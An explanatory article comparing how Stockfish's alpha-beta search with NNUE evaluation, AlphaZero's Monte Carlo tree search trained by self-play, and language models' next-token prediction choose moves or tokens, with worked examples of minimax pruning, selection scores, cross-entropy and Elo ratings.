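# How AlphaZero-style game engines differ from language models: search, learned evaluation and next-token prediction

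## Positions, moves, evaluations and tokens: what the comparison needs

Chess engines and language models are programs that repeatedly choose from a fixed list of options. An engine such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero chooses among the moves that the rules allow. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the next word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and chooses again. Engines surpassed the best human chess players long ago, and IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Language models are much newer, and people use them for tasks no chess engine can do, such as drafting legal documents and giving medical advice.

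In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how a general-purpose computer could play the game. He hoped that a solution would open the way to harder problems, including translation from one language to another. He started with chess partly because its moves and its goal are "sharply defined". Translation lacks such clear definitions, which explains much of the difference between game engines and language models.

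To compare AlphaZero-style engines with language models, we need to know what each system computes when it chooses a move or a token, and what it was trained to get right.

### Positions and the game tree

A position (or state) is all the information about the game at one moment that is needed to apply the rules. For chess, Shannon's list includes where the pieces are, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have already moved (castling depends on it), what the last move was (some pawn captures depend on it), and how many moves have been made since the last capture or pawn move, because the game can end in a draw after fifty. For simplicity, he left out the rule that a game is drawn when a position occurs three times. A program that follows that rule also needs some record of earlier positions.

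A legal move turns one position into another. A game tree starts at the current position, branches to every position that one legal move can reach, branches again for each of the opponent's replies, and continues until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves for a typical chess position and about 80 turns for a typical game, counting each player's turn separately. At that rate, looking two turns ahead means considering 1,225 positions, and looking four turns ahead means about 1.5 million. All 80 turns give roughly 10¹²³ lines of play. For Go, with about 250 legal moves and 150 turns, the same calculation gives about 10³⁶⁰.

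Given the complete game tree, a program could play chess perfectly by labeling the finished games first and then working backward. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Any other position is a draw. Every chess position therefore has a true value, though nobody has been able to compute it for the starting position.

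Shannon showed why a machine can't practically choose a chess move by checking every variation. He estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ variations from the starting position and wrote that a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. The division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years, and a machine a trillion times faster would still need about 10⁹⁴. He also considered a dictionary listing the correct move for every possible position, which would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

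### Evaluation, policy and search

No program can follow the tree to its end, so a program that looks ahead has to stop somewhere and estimate the rest. An evaluation (or value) is a numerical estimate of how well the game will end for the player to move. Shannon based his evaluation on rules of thumb from chess teaching. A queen counts for nine points, a rook for five, a bishop or knight for three and a pawn for one, with small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of moves available.

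Engines score positions in different units. Stockfish uses hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind study of chess-playing networks, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) converted centipawns into winning chances with the standard formula of the chess site Lichess, 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). By this formula, a one-pawn advantage gives a 59% chance of winning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A position from which the player would win 60 games in 100 and lose the other 40 has a value of 0.2 on that scale.

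A policy assigns each legal move a probability that reflects how promising or how likely the move is. AlphaZero's network spreads its probability over 4,672 conceivable chess moves. The program then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.

Search means working out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. An evaluation and a policy both reduce the number of positions the program has to search. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo paper that an evaluation cuts the depth of the tree, because the program can stop at a position and use the estimate instead of searching further. A policy cuts the breadth, because the program can concentrate on the moves with high probability. Considering all 35 moves at each of ten turns of chess leads to about 2.8 million billion positions, while considering only the three most promising leads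 to 59,049. However, a search that narrow misses the move that refutes a plan if that move is fourth on the list.

A program can also play without search, choosing whatever move its network rates highest. Comparing this searchless play with the full engine shows how much of the engine's strength comes from the network and how much the search adds.

### Networks, tokens and transformers

Neural networks produce both the evaluations and policies of modern engines and the words of language models. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a position or text encoded as numbers, applies layers of fairly simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers, such as an evaluation or a list of probabilities. AlphaZero's chess network has 27.6 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

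The network's parameters start out random, so its output is useless at first. To improve it, the training program compares the output with a target and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent, and repeats the process over millions or billions of examples.

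A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Developers usually build the vocabulary, or list of tokens, automatically by merging characters that often appear together. A common word therefore gets its own token, while a rarer one may be split ("lower" into "low" and "er"). Current vocabularies contain about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Tokens can also represent things other than language. Ruoss and colleagues wrote every chess position as a string of 77 tokens and gave each of the 1,968 possible moves its own entry in a list.

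Their networks were transformers, which *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard design for large language models. When a transformer processes a token, a mechanism called attention draws in information from other tokens, and training determines how much weight each one gets. In "the bishop took the rook because it was undefended", attention lets the network use "rook" when it processes "it". A transformer that generates text can draw only on tokens already in the text. Leela Chess Zero's developers have also moved to transformers, so the type of network does not distinguish engines from language models.

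A language model's output also has the same form as a chess policy, which is a set of options with a probability for each. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program draws one of the four words according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

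### Cross-entropy, the loss they share

AlphaZero's policy and a language model even minimise the same loss. Cross-entropy measures how badly a predicted set of probabilities fits a target set. For each option, multiply the target probability by the logarithm of the predicted probability, add up the results, and change the sign:

loss = −Σ (target probability × log predicted probability)

Suppose there are three options and the network predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Here are two targets it might face (the numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones):

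| Option | Prediction | Target from a text | Target from a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Loss | | 0.69 | 0.94 |

In the text column, the next token has already been written, and it was A. The target is 1 for A and 0 for the others, so two of the three terms vanish and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the network had given A a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been 1.61, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The lowest possible loss is zero, which requires putting all the probability on A.

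The search column follows the recipe that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used for AlphaZero. There the target comes from the program's own search, which has looked at the position and divided its preference among the moves. The loss is 0.42 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.94. It cannot reach zero, since even a prediction of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would leave 0.90. (AlphaZero's full loss also includes the squared error of its evaluation against the final result of the game, and a small penalty on large parameters.)

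The formula pulls a network's prediction toward whatever target the training supplies, so you can tell very little from it about what the network will be good at. For a language model in its first stage of training, the target is the next token in a text someone wrote. For AlphaZero, it is the set of move probabilities that a search produced by looking ahead.

### Elo ratings and their pools

To compare players, chess uses Elo ratings, a scale on which a difference in points predicts the expected score between two players. If one player leads the other by d points, the leader's expected score per game is

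1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players get 0.5 each. A lead of 230 points gives 0.79, and a lead of 400 gives 1 / 1.1, or 0.91. Over 100 games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The rating does not distinguish between the two.

The Elo formula predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player on a site would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players whose games produced it. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that reached a Lichess rating of 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. If those ratings belonged to two players in one pool, the formula would predict that the second would score 97% against the first. Ratings are also hard to compare across games. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper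 that the many draws in top-level chess compress its rating scale relative to those of Go and shogi. A claim that a program "plays at 2800" is therefore of little use without the rating of a familiar opponent in the same pool.

### The three kinds of system

Stockfish-style engines rely on search to choose moves. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips branches that cannot change the choice. It evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines with NNUE, a small neural network designed to need little computation to update after each move. The network was trained to predict evaluations of positions. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the target evaluations for Stockfish 16 came from an earlier version of Stockfish that still used human rules of thumb.

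AlphaZero-style systems, of which Leela Chess Zero is the main open one, use a larger network that gives both a policy and an evaluation. To choose a move, the system runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) guided by the network. The search grows a tree one path at a time and averages the evaluations found below each move. The network learns from self-play, games that the system plays against itself. It is trained to match its policy to the move preferences produced by the search and its evaluation to the results of the games.

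A language model, in its basic form, runs its network over the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and samples the next token from those probabilities. It does not build a tree of future positions or score how well the text will turn out. The first stage of its training, next-token prediction, teaches it to give high probability to the token that comes next in a text. If the text records a chess game in which a player blundered, the model is trained to predict the blunder. Developers then train the model further on examples of good responses and on people's preferences between answers. To make a reasoning model, they use reinforcement learning to train it to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

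## How Stockfish searches and evaluates

Stockfish, a free, open-source engine developed by volunteers, chooses its moves by the minimax rule: it assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst case is best. It first uses its evaluation to score the positions at the ends of the lines it has searched, which are called leaves. It then works back to the current position, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where its own side moves.

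### Alpha-beta search on a small tree

Suppose a player can choose among moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. Each resulting position is scored from the first player's point of view, so the opponent wants a low score.

| Move | Scores after the replies, in the order searched | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, then two replies skipped | at most 2 |
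| C | 6, 4, 1 | 1 |

A plain minimax search evaluates all nine leaves, while alpha-beta search reaches the same decision with seven. It examines all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees a score of 3. The first reply to B scores 2. Since the opponent could choose that reply, B can't be worth more than 2, and the program drops it without examining the other replies. The program has to examine all three replies to C, because the first two score 6 and 4 and only the third shows that C is no better than A. If it had examined that third reply first, it would have dropped C after one leaf and needed only five evaluations in all.

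Alpha and beta are bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score the player can already count on, and beta is the score the opponent can hold the player to in the current branch. After the program examines move A, alpha is 3. The first reply to B lowers beta to 2. Once beta is no higher than alpha, the rest of the branch cannot affect the choice, so the program skips it without calculating B's exact value.

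Five is the minimum for this tree. The reason, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, explains, is that the program has to prove two things. To show that the player can get at least 3, it needs one move, A, and all three replies to it. To show that the player can't get more than 3, it needs one good reply to each of the three moves. Each proof takes three leaves, and the two share one (the reply to A that scores 3), which leaves five. In a deeper tree, each proof still follows every option for one side and a single option for the other, so the number of branches multiplies only at every second turn. With b legal moves in each position and a search of d turns, the smallest possible number of leaves is

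b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. The computer scientist Donald Knuth proved that alpha-beta search examines exactly this many when the first move it tries in every position is the best one, a theorem restated in *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011). For chess, with 35 moves and six turns, that comes to about 86,000 leaves instead of 1.8 billion. In the same time, a program with perfect ordering can look about twice as far ahead as plain minimax. With the worst ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing.

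### Finding the best move before searching it

Alpha-beta therefore works well only if the program can guess the best move before it has searched the position. Stockfish bases its guesses on shallower searches. In iterative deepening, an engine searches one turn ahead, then two, then three, and uses the results of each search to order the moves for the next. By the formula above, the searches to depths one through five would examine about 48,000 leaves in total, on top of the 86,000 at depth six. This adds noticeable work, but a badly ordered search to depth six could examine over a billion leaves. Iterative deepening also ensures that the engine always has a move ready when its time runs out.

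Stockfish stores the results of earlier searches in a transposition table because different move orders often lead to the same position. For example, White can push the queen's pawn first and the c-pawn second, or the other way around. Without a table, the engine would search everything below that position twice. Each entry records the position, the search depth, the score, whether that score is exact or only a bound, and the best move. The engine reuses the score if the earlier search was deep enough, and otherwise tries the stored move first. According to *A Minimax Algorithm Better Than Alpha-beta?* (2017), shared positions cut the smallest possible chess tree at depth nine to about a quarter of its size.

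When the table has no move for a position, engines use simpler rules of thumb. They try captures early, because winning material often decides the outcome. They also try moves that recently caused a cutoff in similar positions, and they track which moves have caused cutoffs most often. These rules work well. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one in more than 90% of positions. *A Minimax Algorithm Better Than Alpha-beta?* gives a figure of 97–98% near the top of the tree, where a mistake does the most harm.

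Because the ordering is this good, Stockfish can assume that the first move is best and check only whether each of the others beats it, which takes less computation than finding an exact score. The program searches a move again to find its score only if that move passes the check. According to Plaat, these yes-or-no searches reduce the number of leaves examined by around 20% in tournament-quality programs.

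All of these methods are exact, meaning that a search to a given depth still returns the minimax value for that depth. The transposition table can be an exception, because two positions that look identical on the board can have different values. Draws by repetition and by the fifty-move rule depend on how the game reached a position.

### Where Stockfish gambles

The remaining methods can change the answer. Programmers accept this because the methods save time, which lets the engine search deeper and usually find more than it misses by taking shortcuts.

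Quiescence search keeps the engine from evaluating a position before captures and checks are resolved. Suppose the last move in a line is a queen taking a defended pawn. Counting material at that point would show a gain of one point, but the opponent is about to take the queen, leaving the player eight points down. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues explain that Stockfish's evaluation was considered accurate only for quiet positions, with no captures or checks left to resolve. The engine therefore searches beyond the planned depth, looking mainly at captures and similar forcing moves, and applies the evaluation once the position is quiet. This is much better than stopping in the middle of an exchange, but it can misjudge positions where the best reply is a quiet move.

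In null-move pruning, the program lets a player pass and then runs a reduced search. Passing is normally a serious handicap because it gives the opponent two moves in a row. If the player's position is still good enough for a cutoff, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and skips the full search. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse and the player would be better off passing, which the rules don't allow. Zugzwang arises mostly in endgames, and Stockfish uses simple rules to avoid null-move pruning where zugzwang is likely.

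Futility pruning relies on a similar guess. If the side to move is far behind and almost no search depth remains, the program assumes that one move can improve the evaluation by only a limited amount, and it skips moves that could not close the gap.

With late move reductions, the engine searches moves further back in the ordered list less deeply, because the best move is usually near the front. If one of these later moves does better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. A sacrifice that pays off only after ten turns may look like a loss of material in a seven-turn search, in which case the engine skips the full-depth search. The next round of iterative deepening searches further and may find the payoff.

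Chess programmers had tried selective search much earlier. Plaat describes how early programs, short of computing power, used fixed rules to select sensible moves and missed too many tactics as a result. As soon as computers were fast enough, programmers went back to considering every legal move. Null-move pruning and late move reductions are more reliable because the program uses a short search to choose what to neglect, and can correct a reduction when the result is surprising.

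In Stockfish, move ordering and reductions focus the search on promising moves, largely as the policy does in an AlphaZero-style system, but Stockfish still searches much more widely. The version that AlphaZero played in 2017 examined 70 million positions per second, about 900 times as many as AlphaZero did.

### The handcrafted evaluation

That version scored positions with a weighted sum:

evaluation = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

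Each f is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. The features included material, piece mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops. Material had separate values for the middlegame and the endgame. Human experts designed the features, and the developers set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning. Shannon's 1950 evaluation has the same form, with far fewer terms.

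One of the features, the piece-square table, resembles the neural network that later replaced the whole sum. It gives each kind of piece a value on each square, so a knight in the center may be worth more than one in the corner. When a piece moves, the program subtracts the value for the old square and adds the value for the new one, instead of adding up the whole board again. This saves a lot of time because the program examines millions of positions per second.

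Near the end of a game, Stockfish can also look up exact results in endgame tablebases, which store the true outcome of every position with up to seven pieces. If the current position is in the tables, the engine searches only the moves that preserve the win or the draw. The full seven-piece set takes up about 17 terabytes. The developers report only a limited gain in strength from tablebases in ordinary play.

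### How NNUE works

In August 2020, Stockfish adopted NNUE, a kind of neural network first used for shogi. NNUE applies the same update trick to a much richer description of the board. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on the blog cp4space, gives the details of an early version.

The input describes the board twice, once relative to each king. Each entry is a yes-or-no fact such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". The king can be on any of 64 squares. For each of those, there are 640 combinations of the ten kinds of non-king piece (five per side) and the 64 squares. With one unused slot per king square, that makes 41,024 entries for each king. Nearly all of them are zero, because the board holds at most 30 pieces other than the kings.

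In the first layer, every entry has its own column of 256 learned numbers. The program adds up the columns for the pieces that are present, which gives 256 totals for each king. It keeps these totals in memory, so when a knight goes from g1 to f3, it only has to subtract the column for a knight on g1 and add the column for a knight on f3. A capture takes one more subtraction, for the piece that disappears. Starting from scratch could take 30 additions, and an ordinary network layer that didn't skip the zeros would process all 41,024 columns. A king move takes more work because it changes every entry in that king's description, so the program has to add up those columns again.

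The two sets of totals form a list of 512 numbers, starting with the totals for the player whose turn it is. The program limits each number to the range from 0 to 127, then passes the list through two layers of 32 numbers each and an output layer that gives the score. These last layers have only about 17,500 parameters, compared with 10.5 million in the first. They have to be small because the program computes them in full for every position. Their weights are 8-bit integers, and ordinary processors can multiply many of these at once.

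This early network had more than a third as many parameters as AlphaZero's, so size alone doesn't explain its speed. After an ordinary move, the first layer needs about 1,000 additions and the later layers about 17,000 multiplications, and most of the parameters aren't used. The developers have since taken advantage of this by making the first layer much wider. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a source file from a later version, sets that layer's width at 3,072 numbers and the widths of the next two at only 15 and 32.

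The early network's input did not include castling rights or whether a pawn had just advanced two squares. The network could do without this information because the search applies the full rules, so the effects of castling and en passant appear in the positions the search reaches.

NNUE made Stockfish much stronger, even though it roughly halved the number of positions the engine could examine per second. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 very fast games between the new evaluation and the old one. NNUE won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In a second test, of 40,000 games with more processing power, the lead was 89 points. The old evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time the developers removed its code in August 2023, according to the Stockfish documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*.

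### What the network learns from

The developers trained the first networks on Stockfish's own scores. They had the engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict each resulting score without searching. The network could do better than the handcrafted evaluation used to produce its training data, because a threat that affected the handcrafted score only after several moves could affect the network's score immediately. The developers could then use the improved engine to score new positions and train the next network on those.

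The training data for Stockfish's network changed before version 16, although Ruoss and colleagues still named a handcrafted Stockfish as the source of that data. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Leela Chess Zero team supplied billions of positions for the network in version 14, released in July 2021. Version 16.1 was the first release with no handcrafted evaluation. It also added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge, and gained up to 27 Elo points over its predecessor.

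The two major releases of 2026 changed the network and its training. Version 18 gave the network inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Its search also relied more on "correction history", which adjusts the evaluation when the search has shown a pattern of errors. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, and speeds above 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. The new training process could handle more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela.

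Version 19 removed some threat inputs as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers also retired the small second network, which had underperformed in some positions. Training now accounts for the later rounding of the network's weights to small integers. The training set has grown to hundreds of billions of positions, and a strong Leela network has rescored all of them. The developers report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

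A lead of 44 points corresponds to an expected score of about 56%, a large margin between two engines that rarely lose. But these figures come from matches between successive versions of the same program, so their sum is a poor guide to results against other opponents. *PAWN* (2026) gives estimated ratings of 2747 for the first Stockfish and 3692 for version 18. If both ratings are on the same scale, the first version would be expected to score less than half a point in a hundred games against version 18.

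Stockfish and Leela both now evaluate positions with learned networks, so the old contrast between Stockfish's human chess knowledge and AlphaZero's learning no longer holds. Stockfish's network was trained to imitate another network's evaluations, and Leela's network learned mostly from self-play. The two engines still differ in how they search and how much computation they use on each position.

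### A modern engine on a 1990s computer

Engines have also had thirty years of faster computers, so it isn't obvious how much of their progress comes from better programs. In November 2026 the researcher Nicholas Carlini tested this by running modern chess software on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in 1995, with 64 megabytes of memory (*Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, 2026). He added modern search methods and an NNUE evaluation to Crafty, a competitive program from 1996. He also ran Stockfish, in version 17 according to PurePC's *IBM wydał miliony na Deep Blue* (2026), first in a plain port and then in one tuned to the old processor. Language models wrote the code for him.

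| Engine | Computer | Elo at 1 second per move | Elo at 10 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Modern Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 |
| Stockfish, plain port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 |
| Stockfish, tuned | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 |

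Carlini then had the modern engine on the Pentium Pro play 100 games against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware. The modern engine won 78, drew 17 and lost 5, despite running on a computer about thirty years older. Its score of 86.5% is equivalent to a lead of about 320 Elo points.

He attributes about 720 of a total gain of 1,335 points to better programming. At one second per move, new hardware alone lifted the old Crafty by 615 points, and new methods alone added 719 on the old hardware. Splitting the total this way assumes that the two gains add up, which they may not, since a method that suits a fast processor can work poorly on a slow one. The plain port of Stockfish, for example, gained 350 points at one second per move once Carlini had tuned it to the Pentium. The 720 points also combine better search with better evaluation, so they don't measure NNUE's contribution alone.

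Carlini estimates that the tuned Stockfish would play at about 3300 with the thinking time of a classical game, compared with just under 2800 for Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to Deep Blue. He extrapolated from a measured rating of 3180 at 30 seconds per move, projecting the gains from extra time to about six minutes. Those gains were already shrinking, from roughly 125 points per tripling of time between one and ten seconds to about 70 for the next tripling, and he rounded his projection down to allow for further shrinkage. The comparison also assumes that engine and human ratings are equivalent. Still, the measured rating at 30 seconds is nearly 400 points above Kasparov's, so the conclusion that the tuned Stockfish could have beaten him doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

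An earlier estimate in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* suggests that neural networks weren't necessary for this. It gives Stockfish 8, the handcrafted version that AlphaZero defeated, a rating of about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 desktop PC. Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and examined over 200 million positions per second, but an ordinary computer of the time could probably have done the same job with better search methods and a weighted sum of human chess knowledge.

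## How AlphaZero searches and learns from self-play

AlphaZero also looks ahead before it moves, but it builds its search tree one path at a time. Each pass, or simulation, starts at the current position, follows promising moves, and ends at a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move on the path. The resulting tree may run many turns deep along the best lines but stop after one turn where a move looks poor.

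### One simulation

For each move in the tree, the program keeps three numbers. P is the probability that the network's policy gave the move. N, the visit count, is the number of simulations that have passed through it. Q is the average of the evaluations that those simulations produced. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that DeepMind later generalized into AlphaZero. A simulation has four steps:

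1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program picks the move with the highest score under a rule given below, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
2. Expand. It adds the new position and its legal moves, each with a visit count of zero.
3. Evaluate. The network runs once on the new position and returns a probability for each move and an evaluation. If the game is already over there, the program uses the actual result.
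4. Back up. The program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count, and includes the new evaluation in each average. It reverses the sign at every turn, because a position worth 0.3 to one player is worth −0.3 to the other.

The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search refers to random sampling. Earlier Go programs judged a new position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end, called playouts. AlphaGo still combined playouts with a network's evaluation when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero evaluate new positions with the network alone, though their search is still called Monte Carlo tree search.

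### Choosing which move to explore

At each position on the way down, the program computes a score for every legal move:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves the program has visited less often. The bonus is larger for moves the policy rates highly, shrinks each time the program visits the move, and grows slowly while the program visits other moves. The constant c scales the bonus.

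Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves (the numbers are invented):

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

C has the worst average, but it gets the next simulation because the program has tried it only once. If that simulation returns −0.5, C's average drops to −0.35 and its bonus to 0.50, which lowers its score to about 0.15, so the program tries B next. If the simulation returns +0.5 instead, C's score rises to 0.65 and the program tries C again immediately.

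The rule never permanently discards a move. If the three averages stayed the same after C's bad result, B would get the next 29 simulations. C would get another a few simulations later, because its bonus keeps growing while the program tries other moves.

The policy matters most when there are many legal moves. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, dividing 800 simulations evenly would give each move about three. Under the selection rule, a move with a policy probability of 0.001 may get none, while the leading candidates get hundreds.

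AlphaZero's c grows with the number of visits. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives it as 1.25 plus a logarithmic term. At 800 simulations c is about 1.29, and after a million it would be about 5.2, so in long searches the program puts more effort into moves it has explored little.

When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher average. In the example it would play A. An average based on few visits is unreliable. For example, if the network had mistakenly evaluated C at 0.9 on the first visit, C would have had the best average of the three. A move can collect the most visits only if its average holds up as the program looks deeper. If B really is slightly better than A, it will overtake A in visits as the search continues. With the averages in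 the table, this would happen after about 2,000 simulations in total.

After the opponent replies, the program keeps the part of the tree below the moves actually played and discards the rest, so the next search can reuse some of the earlier work.

### Averaging instead of minimax

AlphaZero values a move by averaging all the evaluations found below it in the search tree, whereas Stockfish's minimax search values a move by its worst case. In the 2017 AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network, whose evaluations can be badly wrong in some positions. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out in an average. Minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest error up to the current position.

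For example, suppose a player has 30 moves, all leading to positions with a true value of 0, and the network's evaluations have independent random errors, typically of 0.1. The average of the 30 evaluations will usually be within about 0.02 of the true value. The highest evaluation, which minimax would use, will be about 0.2 too high.

Because AlphaZero averages the results of its simulations, it can be slow to reject a move when the opponent has a single strong reply. Suppose 100 simulations through a move have averaged 0.3, and the search then finds a reply that makes the move worth −0.8. Even if every later simulation goes through that reply, the average takes another 38 simulations to drop below zero. An alpha-beta search can reject the move as soon as it has a value for the reply. AlphaZero's average eventually reflects the reply too, because the selection rule sends more and more simulations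 to the opponent's best replies. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on the minimax value if it runs long enough.

Averaging also cancels errors only if they differ from one position to the next. If the network's evaluation of a certain kind of blocked position is wrong, its evaluations of most positions below it in the search tree will probably be wrong in the same way, and averaging them won't help.

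Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and alpha-beta programs that used neural networks were too slow to compete with those that used handcrafted evaluations. Silver and colleagues explained why a strong network and an averaging search might work well together despite these earlier results. It does not follow that minimax and neural networks work badly together, and Stockfish has since become much stronger by combining alpha-beta search with a neural network evaluation called NNUE.

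### Fewer positions, more computation on each

In 2017, AlphaZero had one minute per move and could examine about 4.8 million positions in that time (80,000 per second), while Stockfish could examine 4.2 billion. AlphaZero was slower mainly because it ran its large network on every new position.

AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, but made up for this with better evaluations and a more selective search. Extra thinking time also helped AlphaZero more than it helped Stockfish. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a later match in which AlphaZero had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero still won, after examining roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

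### What the network learns from its own games

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network started with random parameters, and both sides used the same network and search. For every position in a game, the program stored π, the share of search visits that each move received. When the game ended, it also stored the result z for the player whose turn it had been in that position: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

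With p for the network's policy, v for its evaluation and θ for its parameters, training reduces

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the evaluation. If the network evaluated a position at 0.2, the term is 0.64 when the player went on to win and 1.44 when the player lost.

The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's visit proportions and the policy. In the example with three moves, the policy was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the visits after 100 simulations were 80, 19 and 1. This makes the target 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the term is 0.66. Training on this position would raise the network's probability for A and lower its probability for C to almost zero. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with those probabilities and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

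The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant that is unrelated to the c in the selection rule. It discourages large parameters, which helps keep the network from fitting chance features of individual training games.

The search's visit counts are a better training target than the network's own policy because they add information from evaluations of positions several turns later and from any games that ended inside the tree. A network trained to match its own policy would learn nothing, since cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues report that the search usually selects much stronger moves than the policy alone. Their finished network was over 2,000 Elo points weaker when it played without search.

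The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if nothing corrected their errors, the program could keep training itself on its own mistakes. The game result, z, provides that correction because the rules of the game determine it, whatever the network predicted. A single result is a noisy guide to how good a position was, since a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later, but much of this noise averages out over millions of games.

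This also explains how the program can learn from a random starting network. At first the network gives the search almost no guidance, so the games are close to random, but some still end in checkmate. The network can first learn to recognize positions just before the end of a game, then positions that lead to those, and so on back toward the opening.

### Exploration and the repeating cycle

A program that plays only the moves it rates highest may never discover that another move is better, so self-play includes randomness. AlphaZero draws each self-play move at random in proportion to the visit counts. In the example, it would play A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%. In matches, it always plays the most visited move.

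The program also adds noise to the policy at the current position before each training search. AlphaGo Zero used 75% of the network's probability and 25% of a random one:

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × noise

The noise consists of random numbers that add up to one, with most of the total falling on a few moves. A move that the network rated at 0.001 could receive noise of 0.4, which would raise its P to about 0.10, enough for the search to explore it properly. If the move is bad, the evaluations below it will be low and the search will soon turn to other moves, but if it is good, the search will visit it more often and the network will learn to rate it higher. AlphaZero adjusted how widely the noise was spread to suit the typical number of legal moves in each game.

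Training repeats a cycle in which the current network and search play games, and the games provide new targets for training the network. This improves the network, which makes the next games stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

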